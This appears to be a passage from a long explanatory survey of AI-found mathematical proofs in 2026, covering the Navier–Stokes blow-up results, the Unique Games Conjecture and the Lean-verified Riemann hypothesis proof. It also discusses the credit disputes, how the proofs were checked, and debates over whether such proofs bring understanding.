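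Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the Navier–Stokes equations have solutions in a generalized sense. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. A much simpler equation shows how blow-up can happen. If a quantity *y* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *y*², then *y* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *t* = 1. The term (*u*·∇)*u* in the Navier–Stokes equations contains the velocity twice and can drive similar growth, while viscosity counteracts it by smoothing the motion. Real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed, so blow-up would mean that the equations fail to describe the fluid.

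The official problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one wins the prize. A and B are the claims that a flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, while C and D are the claims that some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of C, and also of D, in which the fluid even starts at rest.

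C would be easy to prove if the force did not have to be smooth, because anyone could write down a flow that blows up and work out the force needed to produce it. In the simple example, making *y* follow 2/(1 − *t*) instead takes an extra force of −2/(1 − *t*)², which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. A smooth force and all its rates of change must stay finite through the moment of blow-up, so the other terms in the equation must grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly.

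In OpenAI's solution, this happens in a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin thread. The vortex's energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. Fluid moving ten times as fast has a hundred times the energy per unit of volume, so the total energy does not rise if the volume shrinks to a hundredth.

### The idea of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

The strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* recounts that most researchers had followed Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who in 2013 simulated a blow-up on a computer and then accounted for every possible error. Hou and Luo studied a fluid inside a cylinder using the Euler equations, which describe flow without friction. Martínez-Zoroa used no computers in his 2021 thesis. He and Córdoba built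 flows in layers, each finer than the last.

Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the method by writing the equations as *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *N*(*u*) stands for everything except the outside force:

1. Start with a flow $u_{lo}$ that solves the equation with a smooth force $f_{lo}$.
2. Shortly before the intended moment of blow-up, add a finer ripple $u_{hi}$, so that $N(u_{lo} + u_{hi}) = f_{lo} + f_{hi}$.
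3. Choose the ripple so that it is large but needs only a tiny extra force $f_{hi}$.
4. Treat the result as the new starting flow and repeat with a much finer ripple.

Step 3 is possible because the existing flow produces most of the ripple's growth. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) notes that the coarse flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the coarse flow. After infinitely many rounds the flow blows up, and the hope is that the tiny forces add up to a smooth force.

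The last part is difficult because taking a derivative magnifies fine ripples. A ripple *a* sin(λ*x*) has slopes of up to *a*λ, and each further derivative multiplies this by λ. Suppose the *k*th layer has λ = 10ᵏ and needs a force of size 10⁻³ᵏ. The forces and their first two derivatives shrink from layer to layer, but the third derivatives all have size 1 and the fourth grow, so the total force is not smooth. Forces of size $10^{-k^2}$ would be small enough, because their derivatives of every order eventually shrink from layer to layer. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but with a rough force. Two groups using AI then made the force smooth.

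### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's researchers began work on the open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. They gave every open problem to groups of AI agents. The agents were copies of an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored version of the internet and send each other messages. Different groups got different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, with some trying to prove that solutions stay smooth and others that a solution can blow up.

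Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and found a blow-up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

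The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens to produce a 166-page proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, while Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, estimated at least $15 million in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He thought a week later that probably no human had yet read and understood the proof. The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problem, divided up the search and decided when to share ideas between groups.

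### The dispute over credit

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. He had worked on it with Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, for about a year. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they found the proof with the help of Anthropic's models. They checked it in Lean within a week and were still rewriting it for human readers when OpenAI heard about it. Buckmaster published early and apologized that the Euler paper was "AI slop".

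Buckmaster was suspicious because few other people were trying to prove blow-up with a smooth force, and he and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them, and said publicly that he did not know. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. At first it said that anonymized data from their use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Live Science, it has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were the first to obtain the Euler result with a smooth force.

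The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes, but even on OpenAI's account it was a valuable hint, of the kind Gowers proposed to count when judging how hard a proof is to find. It suggested that some Millennium problems were now within reach, and OpenAI directed its computing power accordingly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a wider problem of trust, because mathematicians may no longer feel safe using a company's tools on unpublished work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's share of the credit is not in doubt, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

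### Blow-up without a force

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge removed the outside force. Their result is stronger because it refutes statements about undisturbed fluids that OpenAI's proof had left open. The table lists the five results, all of which relied heavily on AI.

| Equations | Outside force | Who announced it | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 7 September |
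| Euler | None | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Euler | None | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | November |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster | November |

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy for Navier–Stokes as one that experts had expected to work. It uses a flow that keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself. If a flow solves the equations without a force, so does a copy at half the size, twice the speed and a quarter of the duration. Suppose a swirl takes one second to become such a copy. The next copy forms in a quarter of a second, and the one after that in a sixteenth. Infinitely many copies take only

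$$1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots = \tfrac43$$

seconds, and the speed doubles each time. Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate flow of this kind, then proved that an exact one lies close to it.

Both November proofs have Lean versions. Tao called the Euler paper human-readable. He considered the Navier–Stokes paper only "technically" readable and thought it still needed rewriting to a professional standard, though its general strategy was clear.

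### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Some came with Lean proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) lists some of the results he cared about most, including a faster way to multiply large grids of numbers and a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Another was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove since about 2009.

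The conjecture, due to Subhash Khot, concerns lists of equations such as

$$x_1 - x_2 = 1,\qquad x_2 - x_3 = 1,\qquad x_1 - x_3 = 0 \pmod 5.$$

The first two imply that *x*₁ − *x*₃ = 2, so at most two of the three can hold. If all the equations on a list can hold together, a solution is easy to find, because once one unknown is given a value, each equation fixes the value of another. But if a random 1% of the equations are faulty and nobody knows which, a chain of 500 deductions has less than a 1% chance of avoiding every faulty one.

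Khot conjectured that when the modulus is a large enough prime, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1% of the equations on a list, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. A fast general method for finding such values would then also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including the true-or-false conditions that SAT solvers work on.

The Unique Games proof also sets limits for many practical problems. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always gets at least about 87.8% as many links as the best division, and the proof implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

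Proofs of this kind need a code, a way of writing out a proposed solution with so much repetition that comparing just two places in the text gives a good chance of spotting a mistake. Each possible comparison becomes one equation. Earlier attempts, using the long code and the Hadamard code, had stalled. Moshkovitz found that OpenAI's proof used a recursive construction that was completely new to her, which she described in a text message as "some alien craziness".

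This is stronger evidence of originality than the unit distance disproof, which used familiar ingredients and a new step that was easy to state afterwards. A specialist who had worked on the problem for about 17 years did not recognize the main construction. But she thought there might be a proof using a more natural code, so the machine's first proof may not be what Tao would call the right one.

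Moshkovitz was much less impressed by the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how that work could be used despite known obstacles, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI. When she wanted to know exactly what one component was supposed to achieve, GPT-6 Astra had to piece the answer together from claims throughout the paper.

### Can a correct solution do harm?

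Tao wrote in his September post that without understanding, even the Navier–Stokes problem matters much less to mathematics than the popular media suggest. Baker quotes a stronger version of this argument in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. In it, Tao argues that pure mathematicians usually pose a problem because they know from experience that human attempts to solve it will develop the field, and that people will learn more by digesting the partial and complete solutions. A machine that supplies the answer too early can disrupt this process, especially if its owner does not reveal how it did so. Tao concludes that the result can be "a net negative for the progress of mathematics as a whole".

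Whether an AI result does harm depends on what mathematicians would have done without it. Harm seems most likely when they already have a productive method and are getting closer. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were in that position, and Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the work themselves. Several groups whose problems appeared in the October release were in the same position. Harm seems less likely when experts are stuck, or when most of them believe the wrong answer, as with the unit distance problem.

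Mathematicians can keep working on fluids after a proof exists, but Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that many leave once the main credit has been claimed. They might leave even if a machine's proof were well written, so better writing by models would answer only part of Tao's objection.

On 11 September, Tao published the Fields medallists' declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Its 25 signatories include Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Hairer and Viazovska. They wrote, as Tao had in the summer, that solving a famous problem used to be a sign of new insight. AI companies instead treat such problems as benchmarks, and the signatories called the companies' goals and those of mathematicians "severely misaligned". They warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". They also complained that companies rush to announce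 solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite the people behind the old ones. They expected the same problem in other professions where years of training develop a person's judgment as well as make a product.

The declaration makes few specific demands. It calls on mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues urgently, and says that the people who control the technology will largely decide whether the field benefits. Unlike the Leiden Declaration, it contains no list of recommendations, so a company could agree with all of it and still not know what to change. Tao regretted that there had been no time for wider consultation. OpenAI consulted eminent mathematicians before its October release, but Moshkovitz still received a paper she could hardly read.

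### Answers that leave work behind

Programmers use the term technical debt for the future cost of a quick, untidy solution. Henry Cohn, a mathematician who had tried for years to solve the sphere-packing problem that won Viazovska a Fields Medal, applied the idea to AI proofs. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the cost builds up in several ways:

- *People ask the wrong questions.* Someone who lacks the relevant understanding usually can't tell which result would be useful, so a supply of answers on request does not meet the need.
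- *Readers have to rebuild the ideas.* Nobody comes to understand anything deeply by absorbing it passively, even from a skilled teacher. A messy proof makes this work longer and more unpleasant.
- *Tidying up earns little credit.* Bessis had made the same complaint in April.

Cohn's example of such a debt is a proof by a human mathematician. Shinichi Mochizuki published a long proof of the *abc* conjecture, which concerns whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c*, but other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully. Cohn says that even if the proof is correct, it has not had the influence that such a proof should have. By contrast, he was glad that Viazovska solved his own problem, because her solution opened up new work for him and others.

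The comparison with software is imperfect, because untidy code can break a program that people depend on, whereas an ugly proof still establishes its theorem if Lean has checked it. Mathematicians can use the theorem and ignore the proof. The ugliness becomes a problem only when someone wants to adapt the argument to a new case or find out why it works. Models may also help with that, as GPT-6 Astra did for Moshkovitz, though she still had to know what to ask.

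### Is mathematics like chess?

Buckmaster called the new results a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People still play chess, so perhaps mathematicians should carry on in the same spirit. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) see some truth in this advice, citing the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between the aim of a game, which is to win, and the purpose of playing it. In Twister, for example, winning is the aim but not the reason people play. De Toffoli and Duede still reject the comparison with chess, because mathematics is not a game and its results have a value beyond the pleasure of finding them.

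De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use. They say the answer OpenAI provided on 8 September had a logical proof but not clearly an intelligible one, so OpenAI had not yet really solved the problem. They ask for both because an inspiring argument with gaps can also block progress, as Jaffe and Quinn had complained about Thurston.

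Oddly, this use of "solved" would make the Unique Games proof a mere answer in early October and a solution a month or two later, though nobody had changed a line of it. It is simpler to say that OpenAI's models solved both problems and that people had yet to understand the solutions. De Toffoli and Duede's other argument does not depend on what "solved" means. They say that even if AI produced perfectly intelligible proofs, mathematicians would still form new concepts, ask new questions, connect distant fields and teach.

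In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Nestor Guillen (2026) wants mathematicians to take pride in machine results. He borrows the view that a large model is a cultural technology, a way for people to use what others have learned. He connects this with Herbert Simon, co-author of the Logic Theorist, who observed that individuals have limited time and information and so build shared systems to handle both. On this view, a new idea in a model's output is an achievement of the community whose work it was trained on, and Thurston's kind of digestion remains that community's main purpose. Guillen stresses that he is defending the technology, not the companies that sell it.

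Guillen felt that Buckmaster's tribute to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supported his view, and the Navier–Stokes story does fit it well. The Unique Games proof fits less easily, because an expert found its central construction alien. Moshkovitz later summed up the construction as "Hadamard with a noise test", which suggests that it also built on earlier human work. But that does not settle who should get credit for the new part, or who should be able to use the model that found it. Baker worries that frontier research will depend on expensive computing that very few people can get. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that such costs tend to fall.

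### Proofs that give people something to do

Aaronson had little patience with colleagues who kept finding reasons why each new result did not count. He wrote that he expected to prove theorems only for enjoyment or instruction, no longer because anyone needed him to. He also called human mathematicians "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems, a line quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). This is compatible with Tao and Cohn's view, since they never claimed that people would remain the best provers. But it makes their case more urgent, because people who no longer lead in proving theorems need another reason to learn how to do it.

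OpenAI defended its release by saying that the world should know how fast AI is progressing and what to expect from coming models. It also said that it wanted to empower scientists and would not claim the prize. The first reason is good, because mathematicians can't prepare for abilities that companies keep secret. But OpenAI could have demonstrated its model's abilities on a different problem, since two people were about to publish on this one.

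The best reply to the protest was the work mathematicians did next. Moshkovitz spent nearly all her time for several weeks studying the Unique Games proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and GPT-6 Astra. Minzer had earlier been competing with the AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of OpenAI's proof reached him on 11 September, and that three researchers then rushed to publish a milestone of their own. By 4 November Moshkovitz could give a three-hour public lecture on where the old codes had failed and how the new one avoids their limitations. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, adds that she had found parts of the proof that were interesting in their own right, such as a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. Other experts were writing more readable versions of the proof.

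The same thing happened faster with Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's 2009 conjecture about when quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. A start-up proved it with an internal Claude model and announced the result in early November. By then, four computer scientists had written an exposition that Aaronson called beautiful. With the sum-product result in May, that makes three machine proofs that people soon explained or built on, which counts against the idea that such proofs inevitably leave a field barren.

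All three concerned problems with experts who were eager to read the proof. Four leading specialists worked for weeks on one of the 372 results from 6 October, and few of the others are likely to get that much attention. Aaronson was delighted that his conjecture was true but also "fatigued", and he wondered whether there would ever be time to digest everything. In late October, his students told him that an OpenAI model had refuted another central assumption of his field.

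## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one has read, November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had already worked with Buckmaster on the fluid equations, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code and came with a four-page note but no paper. It added to the results that Aaronson feared nobody would have time to digest. Few people had expected a proof so soon. In May, *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) had described the hypothesis as a problem that hardly anyone was working on. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected it to remain unproved until about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

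### Why the proof mattered more than the answer

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which can be written either as a sum over all whole numbers or as a product over all primes *p*:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

Here *s* is a complex number with real part above 1, and a standard technique extends the function to every other value of *s* except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It is also zero at infinitely many points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½.

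The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. Give every power of a prime *p* the weight log *p*, and add up the weights of all such powers up to *X*. The total is close to *X*, and a zero with real part β makes it stray by an amount that grows like $X^\beta$. If *X* is 10¹², then β = ½ gives a million and β = ¾ gives a billion. The hypothesis therefore means that the primes keep as close to their expected number as they possibly can. (There are 37,607,912,018 primes below 10¹², and the usual estimate is only about 38,000 too high.)

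Almost nobody thought the hypothesis was false, since computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros. That is why Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, calls its truth "almost the least interesting thing" about the news. But a proof is still useful. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller found a fast test for primes that is guaranteed to be correct only if a generalized form of the hypothesis holds. Alpöge's release proves that form too, so people can now rely on the test without reading the proof.

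Number theorists wanted to know why the nontrivial zeros all lie on one line. Pagel expects the code to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where in the code to look for them.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

In August Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis had failed but had produced a new partial result about the zeta function. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the result, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did. The successful attempt took about six weeks. According to Mowshowitz, the timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October, with an argument that OpenAI had released that day, and ends on 16 November.

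The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis. Take a suitable polynomial *f* and work modulo a prime *p*. About half of the *p* possible values of *x* should make *f*(*x*) a square. The counterpart says that the true number differs from *p*/2 by at most a fixed multiple of √*p*. Stepanov's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Build a nonzero polynomial that has a zero at every *x* for which *f*(*x*) is a square. Make each one a zero of multiplicity *m*, in the way that 3 is a zero of multiplicity 2 of (*x* − 3)².
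2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity, so there are at most *D*/*m* such values of *x*.
3. With the smallest *D* that the construction allows, this bound is *p*/2 plus an error. One part of the error grows with *m* and another shrinks like *p*/*m*. They balance when *m* is near √*p*, and the error is then of that size too.

The same argument for non-squares gives a matching lower bound.

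Stepanov could create repeated zeros because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so multiplicity has no obvious meaning for them. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind, and each lift substitutes for some multiplicity.

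Maier credits Claude with the idea of the chain. But in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and steered the work towards a comparable situation for the primes. The toy setting "led us" to try chaining theta lifts, and Claude then proposed a length of about √*X* links for the weighted count of primes up to *X*. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he also asked what else the length could have been. √*X* is a natural guess given Stepanov's √*p*. Presumably the surprise was that a chain could get longer as *X* grows and still be useful, much as the number fields grow in the unit distance proof.

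After that, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced" him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts his months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. So the proof is strong evidence of what Claude can do when an expert picks the direction, but weaker evidence of what it could do alone. The only account of who did what is Alpöge's. Claude compiled the timeline for him, and he warned that his descriptions of the parts he knew least might make no sense.

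### The paper that Alpöge did not publish

Alpöge said that a version in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages, and that it would be wrong to post such unreadable "slop". He said its first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. Three days later he withdrew the page count. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge called it a joke and put the real figure at about 60,000. He said he had aimed for length because he finds big numbers funny and could not produce anything readable anyway. Imperatrice (2026), in *« C’était une blague »*, adds that he admitted the code was full of rubbish, although computers had verified it.

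Neither figure is a guide to how long the proof needs to be. Many people went on repeating the first one, Pagel among them.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI produces. Torres lists them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
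3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered these questions for the Riemann hypothesis in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement expresses "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organizations that support the Lean software and its Mathlib library, endorsed it.

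The formal statement is older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put it into Mathlib. In essence it is

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The statement excludes 1 as a precaution, because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib gives zeta a made-up value at 1, where the actual function is infinite. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit a proof, because it was in the library before anyone had one.

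Compiling the code mainly required computing power. Jay (2026) says in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that it took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and all obtained the same raw proof.

The third question is about tricks such as Rute's, which redefined the plus sign so that Lean accepted 1 + 0 = 0. To rule these out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in that file.

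Maier reports a further result that makes a mistake in the definitions even less likely. Volunteers combined the proof with existing formal work to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. For every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum σ(*n*) of its divisors satisfies

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \log\log n,$$

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. At *n* = 5,040 the inequality just fails, since the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. A reader can check that Lean states this correctly without knowing anything about the zeta function. Even if Mathlib had defined zeta wrongly, Robin's inequality would still imply the real hypothesis.

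Buzzard had good reason to ask about bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a flaw that let Lean accept a very short false proof of that theorem. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. To guard against similar flaws, volunteers exported the Riemann proof to a plain file, so that no hidden code could interfere, and ran several independently written checkers on it. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

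The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that nanoda, an independent checker, found no error in 1,484,729 declarations. A few of the longest runs by other people were unfinished on 22 November, but no checker had rejected the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented many of the checks, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

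### The generalized hypothesis

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the theorem about the zeta function. Alpöge's release contains four more, about related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions. One example is

$$L(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} - \frac{1}{7^s} + \cdots,$$

which mathematicians use to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. Miller's test needs the hypothesis for functions of this kind.

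Mathlib's ready-made statement does not cover these functions, so the release has its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the wording and shows that changing one symbol would make some of the statements false. They concern zeros with real part strictly greater than 0, and changing the condition to "at least 0" would include zeros that the generalized hypothesis was never meant to cover. For example, removing the prime 2 from the product for zeta gives (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(*s*), which counts as a Dirichlet *L*-function and is zero whenever 2⁻ˢ = 1. This happens at *s* = 0 and at points spaced about 9.06 apart above and below it, all with real part 0.

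Rubinstein's checks covered all five theorems, and he explains why the formal statements match the usual ones. The generalized theorems therefore have the same kind of machine support as the classical one, though fewer people had examined their wording beforehand. Maier points out that "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often refers to much broader families of functions than these theorems cover. Alpöge expects the method to extend further with more time.

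### Who understands the proof?

Alpöge says he has yet to master large parts of the mathematics, and Maier concluded that nobody, Alpöge included, could explain the argument from beginning to end. Alpöge does understand the plan he started from and why Stepanov's method suggested it. That is part of understanding a proof, but it would not be enough to answer a referee's questions about the theta lifts.

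The checkers have no claim to understanding the proof, since they apply fixed rules to one step after another. Claude has a better claim, because it suggested the length of the chain and carried out the parts that were beyond Alpöge's expertise. There is still no test of whether it grasps the argument as a whole. One possible test would use the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which has the same kind of symmetry as zeta but has zeros off the critical line. Someone who understood why the proof works could say which step fails for that function. Rewriting the code is weaker evidence of understanding, because a model can try many changes and keep those that Lean accepts.

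Anthropic's earlier work on Fermat's Last Theorem formalized a proof that number theorists already understood, so they lost nothing by ignoring the code. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13 million lines in 11 days. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, said people learned nothing about mathematics from the result. With the Riemann hypothesis, the code came first, and readers of the note got only fragments of a plan. Even the four colour proof, which no person could check in full, had a plan that people could follow.

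On the day of the release, Tao ranked the November proofs by how well people understood them. The Riemann proof came last, behind the two about fluids, because it existed only in Lean. According to Torres, Tao's first impression was that it draws on much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of proved and conjectured links between number theory and symmetry. The proof was incomplete by the rule Tao had proposed in the summer, because nobody could yet give an expert-level talk on it. Aaronson expected the proof to turn out correct but thought distilling its ideas would take years.

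On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted, a year earlier than planned, a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo's draft was at least written for people to read, but it is a separate attempt and does not explain Alpöge's proof.

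### Attempts to shorten and explain it

Volunteers began by looking for code that the proof did not need. Jay describes a project called rh-trim, which found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including entire established theories that Mathlib lacked. Number theorists already know many of those theories from books and papers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand the proof. But deleting unused code removed at most 8% of the total, and the trimmed version never compiled.

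Rewriting worked far better. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a new version of the whole development in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and one of about 300,000 with explanatory notes and a guide for readers. Both prove the same five theorems. Rubinstein checked the compact edition, which passed all six checkers after five hours. Alpöge had predicted that people would soon simplify the argument massively, and he was right within a week, at least in terms of code.

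Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This assumes that the original code matched 250,000 pages, the figure Alpöge had withdrawn. Assuming 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Neither number is reliable, because code written to be short contains more mathematics per line, but they are some evidence that a proof of readable length may exist.

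Rubinstein has made the most detailed attempt to put the argument into words. His working guide, written with Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini, had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 a day later. It covers only the zeta function and starts from the end of the argument. The hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two other estimates. An upper bound can be enough because a zero off the critical line would make such sums rise above their expected size as well as fall below it.

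The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, stated in classical language, but does not fully prove any of them. It also works through the simplest case, which involves a figure-eight curve called the lemniscate, and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. A reader can learn how the last stage works and what is still to be explained, but not yet why the main inequality is true.

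A finished guide would need to be checked against the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose October paper Torres summarizes, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A similar mismatch could occur here if a model wrote a plausible account of an argument that the Lean code does not contain. Rubinstein reduces this risk by stating which steps he takes from the code.

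Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

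## Do the models understand? The main accounts applied to the record of 2026

When Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could explain it from beginning to end, and nobody had tested whether Claude could. Such a test would partly settle whether Claude understands the proof. The rest depends on what it means to understand, and there are at least five accounts of that. Two people can agree on everything AI did in 2026 and still disagree about whether it understands mathematics, because they hold different accounts.

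### Understanding as ability

The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are both sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65. The same holds for any two such numbers, because

$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2.$$

Anyone can check this formula by multiplying out, but it seems to come from nowhere. A second proof uses the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The norm of *a* + *bi* is *a*² + *b*², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Since 2 + *i* has norm 5 and 3 + 2*i* has norm 13, their product, 4 + 7*i*, has norm 65, so 65 = 4² + 7².

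Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses this example to show that a proof can do more than establish that a theorem is true. He argues that understanding consists of abilities to reason with mathematics. A reader who has grasped the second proof can replace *i* with √−2 and show that the product of two numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*² also has that form, as in 3 × 11 = 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². The first proof is less helpful for extending the theorem in this way.

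Avigad deliberately sets aside whether the reasoner is a student, a neural network or a whole research community. His account is therefore the easiest to test on a model and the most favourable to models.

The account doesn't specify how many abilities are enough. Avigad accepts this, because people are equally vague when they say that a student understands complex analysis. A bigger difficulty is that a model can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. An examiner can usually infer that a student who can prove a hard theorem can also find a mistake in someone else's attempt, but has to test a model for both abilities.

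### Reconstructing a proof's plan

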